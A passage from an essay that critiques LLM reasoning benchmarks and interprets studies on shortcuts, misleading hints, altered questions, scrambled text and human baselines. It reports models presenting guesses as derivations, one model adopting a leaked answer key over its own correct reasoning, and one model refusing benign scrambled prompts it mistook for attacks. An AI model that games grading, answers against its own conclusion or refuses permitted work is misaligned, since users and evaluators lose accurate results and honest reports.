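Ren, Zhai and colleagues (*Right Answer, Wrong Method*, 2026) looked for shortcuts in the solutions themselves. They define "solution hacking" as reaching the correct answer while replacing an essential step with a guess, a search or a half-remembered formula. For example, a model might guess a general formula from three cases without proving it. A panel of three models judged each solution without seeing the correct answer.

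The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam questions. Of the answers that earned credit on the two harder levels, it flagged 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 21% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and 44.1% for GPT-4.1. MorphoBench includes 120 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, so some of the correct baseline answers may be guesses that a misleading hint could easily change. Wang and colleagues could check this by having judges grade the original solutions, then seeing whether flagged answers became wrong more often than the others when the hints were added.

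The shortcut rates are rough estimates. The panel agreed with human experts on 75.4% of solutions, but a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on 65%. The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the misses outnumbered the false alarms. At those error rates, misses outnumber false alarms only when more than about 30% of solutions really are shortcuts, so the low rates for the strongest models could be too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate could also be too low, because it was on the panel and its solutions were flagged only if both of the other judges agreed.

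One of the printed examples is also debatable. The task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated their size from the sixth root, tested nearby numbers and found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it replaces a number-theoretic derivation. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so the matching product proves the answer is correct. Their own guidelines accept testing candidates when the check is conclusive.

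In their most useful experiment, they instructed three models to derive each answer rigorously or say that they couldn't. With the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell from 34.7% to 31.3%. Of the 8.2 points lost, 4.8 came from correct answers reached by shortcuts and 3.4 from properly derived ones. On competition mathematics, one version of the instructions raised the properly derived share from 51.9% to 56.2%, so some models had evidently taken shortcuts on problems they could solve properly.

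#### Familiar questions

If models rely on shortcuts, their accuracy should also drop more on questions they have seen before. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that changing the surface form of MMLU questions lowered six models' accuracy by 7.0 points on average, but by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. It describes these as the domains with the most contamination, meaning that test questions had leaked into training data. However, it also ranks science and technology first for contamination and the humanities last, which fits poorly with such a large drop in ethics.

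Akimitsu's problems are private, so memorising the questions can't explain the drop in accuracy. A more general habit still could, such as using every number in a problem in the calculation.

An alteration might raise accuracy by disrupting a bad habit. Halder and colleagues suggest this is why one irrelevant sentence raised QwQ-32B's accuracy on blood-relations puzzles from 42.47% to 45.21%. These percentages fit 62 and 66 correct answers out of 146. A net gain of four answers isn't significant in a paired test even if no answer went from right to wrong (p = 0.125), so chance is a simpler explanation. Irrelevant sentences lowered the same model's accuracy by 3.1 points on seating puzzles and 3.9 points on puzzles about codes.

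### Reasonable trust in a hint

Following a hint isn't always a mistake. Suppose a solver is 60% sure of option A on a four-option question, and an expert who is right 90% of the time chooses C. If both spread their errors evenly over the wrong options and err independently, the odds in favour of C over A are

(0.9 / 0.1) ÷ (0.6 / 0.4) = 6 to 1.

The solver should switch. In general, a solver should switch to the expert's answer when the expert's reliability is greater than the solver's confidence in its own answer. A solver who is 99% sure of A should keep it.

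If a model's trust in the prompt is reasonable, it should defer more to reliable sources, and less when it is sure of its own answer. Of the models that Ravikiran and Vohra tested, Gemma-4-31B fits the first prediction but Qwen3-32B doesn't. Qwen3-32B switched to the source's answer in at least a quarter of cases even when the source was right only 20% of the time. Such a source should persuade only a solver who is less than 20% sure of its own answer.

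The rule also separates two kinds of deference that look the same in the scores. Step-3.5-Flash worked out the correct anatomy of the bronchi, then gave the answer in the supposed key. A leaked key is evidence of what the grader will accept, and the model may have used it that way without revising its conclusion about the anatomy. If so, it failed in honesty or purpose more than in reasoning.

MorphoBench's hints deserve different levels of trust, since a solver can test the advice about equal matrix entries but perhaps not the claim about the botanical garden. Differences between models in how much they trust the hints would help explain why the hints shifted o4-mini's log-odds more than Gemini-2.5-Pro's, even though the two had almost the same baseline.

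#### Assuming a typing error

A model can also trust the asker too much by assuming that an odd question contains a slip. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly by changing a phrase or so in each of 158 simple Chinese problems so that the correct answer changed too. In one original problem, two cars drive towards each other from cities 300 kilometres apart, and the model must work out when they will meet. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet.

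Scores fell by 52 points on average, and models often gave the solution to the familiar problem. They may have been reproducing a memorized answer, or they may have treated the alteration as the asker's mistake. The researchers then added a guarantee that the problems were correct and an instruction to follow their literal meaning. The average loss shrank only to 47 points, so the assumption of a mistake explains perhaps a tenth of the original loss. It explains more for OpenAI's o1, whose score on the altered problems rose from 30% to 41% with the instruction. But the instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the *original* problems from 82% to 44%, and Yan and colleagues observed that models often became too strict about wording.

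All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the loss is weak evidence about current ones. The design is still useful because it tests whether trust in the prompt explains the loss, by removing the models' reason for that trust. MorphoBench could do the same by warning models that some hints are wrong. If accuracy recovered, that would show the models were able to solve the problems but had trusted the hints.

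Trust in advice can't explain the harm done by distractors, but a weaker trust that questions mention only what matters might.

### A question that is no longer valid

Flawed distractors explained the drop in the rerun of GSM-NoOp, and flawed questions could account for much of the loss from MorphoBench's obscured cues.

The original questions may be wrong too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which found that 16 of the reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. That rate may not apply to the 120 questions that MorphoBench borrowed, because the 99 all required several steps of reasoning and experts also reviewed the 120. A wrong answer key tends to make a drop smaller, because a model that solves such a question correctly gets no credit for either version, so its score on that question can't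 fall.

Translation can also introduce flaws. Yan and colleagues report that o1 also failed the problem about the cars in English, where the altered version has them "travel in the opposite directions". That phrase can describe two cars that are about to meet, so the familiar answer fits a fair reading of the English. The Chinese phrase clearly means that the cars are moving apart.

Flaws in the altered questions can't fully explain the drops, because accuracy also falls when the designer has ruled out most flaws, as in GSM-DC. In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues had a judge model check samples of every alteration, and three experts labelled samples of the riskiest ones, such as typing errors and deleted words. The question kept all its crucial information in 99.8% of the cases, but average accuracy still fell by as much as 21%.

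### A failure to read the text

A model may reason well about a question it has misread. The main part of the Robust Reasoning Benchmark tests this with 13 changes to the text of 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. One change reverses the letters of each word, so the baker problem would begin "A rekab sllif 6 syart". Others write the text in a zigzag across a grid or mix the words of two problems. A program can reverse every change exactly, so no information is lost. Where a change needs decoding, the prompt explains how it works.

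| Model | Average drop |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

The largest average drop for an open model was about 54%. Claude's drop was 52%, but for a different reason: it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attack. A benchmark needs to record refusals separately, because they are neither misreadings nor mistakes in reasoning.

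Layout strongly affected the open models' accuracy. Qwen3-30B scored 16% on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth in rows, and about 1% when the same text ran up and down in columns. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 99% to 65%. The mathematics was identical, so the difference must come from reading the grid. Isolating the letters breaks up the tokens that models are used to.

The size of the drops is harder to interpret because decoding uses tokens. Golikov and colleagues allowed only 32,000 tokens for decoding and solving together, and counted an unfinished answer as wrong. Some of the open models' losses could therefore come from the token limit. To test decoding and solving separately, the researchers could grade the decoded text alone, then give the model a clean copy to solve.

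#### Typing errors and the quality of reasoning

In Brittlebench, typing errors and misplaced spaces in programming tasks cut Qwen-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. According to Romanou and colleagues, the models copied the broken words into their code, which then wouldn't run even when its logic was sound. The drop was therefore not mainly a failure of reading or reasoning.

One experiment tested whether reasoning protects a model from noise in the text. Claude Opus 4.5 answered multiple-choice questions with and without written reasoning, on clean text and on text with typing errors, missing words or extra spaces.

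| | Clean text | Altered text | Drop (points) | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without written reasoning | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 | 0.33 |
| With written reasoning | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 | 0.32 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that reasoning slightly protects the model against noise, by 0.41 points. This effect nearly disappears on the log-odds scale. Written reasoning made the model more accurate on both clean and noisy text but barely changed its sensitivity to the noise.

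GPT-5, used as the judge, scored the written reasoning about two points lower out of 100 on the altered text. Answers were also more often correct when the reasoning scored higher, and Romanou and colleagues infer that reasoning helps mainly when the noise hasn't damaged it. But GPT-5 had the correct answer while grading, so reasoning that led to a different answer would naturally have looked worse. Part of the link between quality and accuracy therefore comes from the grading method.

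#### Simple questions for the newest models

The newest models still misread things, especially pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 85.8%. The best consistent score was 92.4%, for GPT-6.2 Astra (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Some of this drop comes from requiring repeated success. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get four answers in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row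 61%. The lower average therefore doesn't show that the variants were harder than the originals.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. A model that fails a MorphoBench question with obscured cues may therefore have misread the picture and then reasoned correctly from that misreading.

The exam isn't a fair sample of easy questions, though. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it in four tries and the failure looked absurd. Models would presumably be more consistent on ordinary easy questions.

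### The case for a failure of reasoning

Most of this evidence is compatible with reading the accuracy drops as failures of reasoning. Deciding which facts matter is part of reasoning, and a model that exhausts its budget on irrelevant numbers has failed to do it. Testing advice before using it is also part of reasoning, and a model that follows the hint about equal matrix entries has failed to try a simple counterexample. A shortcut, by definition, replaces the reasoning that the question tests. Golikov and colleagues say a model that truly understands concepts and how to manipulate them should withstand superficial changes and logical distractions.

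This reply is most convincing when an alteration is valid, written in ordinary language and free of bad advice. GSM-DC comes close. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (Borah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) is another example. It rewrote 1,108 logic questions in equivalent but less familiar forms, for instance by replacing the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 with Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Two computer science students checked both versions of every question. Performance fell by 41% to 49% on average from the originals. The new questions are somewhat harder, because decoding the planets is an extra reasoning step. The question also has to state the code, since Jupiter stands for 6 but is the fifth planet from the Sun. Even so, a solver who understood the original should be able to manage the substitution.

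The reply is weaker as an argument that models *can't* reason. Training on distractors closed most of the gap for the small Llama model in the GSM-DC study. Some models produced proper derivations once Ren and colleagues insisted on them. In Humanity's First Exam, the five best models solved every family when Kelly and colleagues counted the best of four tries. These results suggest that many models can reason but do so unreliably.

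Reliability matters to anyone who depends on the answers, but it is a matter of degree. GPT-5.4's 3% drop on scrambled text is hard to reconcile with the view that strong models only match familiar wording.

### People on the same questions

If people lose as much accuracy as models do, a drop is poor evidence of a defect specific to models. In a randomised trial, Khouja and colleagues gave 172 people either the original or the disguised version of six language puzzles. Performance was 5.7% lower on the disguised versions, probably because the spelling looked strange. Some of the models' loss may have the same cause. However, the team chose easy puzzles that beginners had a chance of solving, so the human figure can't be subtracted from the 11-point gap in the best model scores.

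The volunteers who took LogiHard showed a far smaller drop in ability on the combined questions than any of the models, which supports the view that the models' reasoning is weak. But people may do better on formal logic than on other kinds of question, some of which are well known for misleading them. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) reports results for a reflection question, a type designed to have a tempting wrong answer. Among people who hadn't seen the question before, 33.3% gave the tempting answer, compared with 13.7% of those who had. Familiarity seems to raise human scores too, although people who have seen such puzzles may also be better at them.

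People and models can make the same mistakes. *Evaluation of medium-large Language Models at zero-shot closed book generative question answering* (2023) tested much weaker models than today's and found that people also fell for some of the trick questions, often giving the same wrong answers as the models or very similar ones. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) starts from the finding that deliberately obscured program code is harder for people to understand, and tests language models against the results of a human study.

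None of these comparisons involves misleading hints at the key steps of a hard problem. A human comparison for MorphoBench would need experts who can solve the original questions. Half would see each question with its hints and half without, and some would hear beforehand that the hints might be wrong. Humanity's First Exam needs a different human comparison, because its questions are chosen as ones most people can answer, and that is a lower standard than answering every variant correctly on every try.
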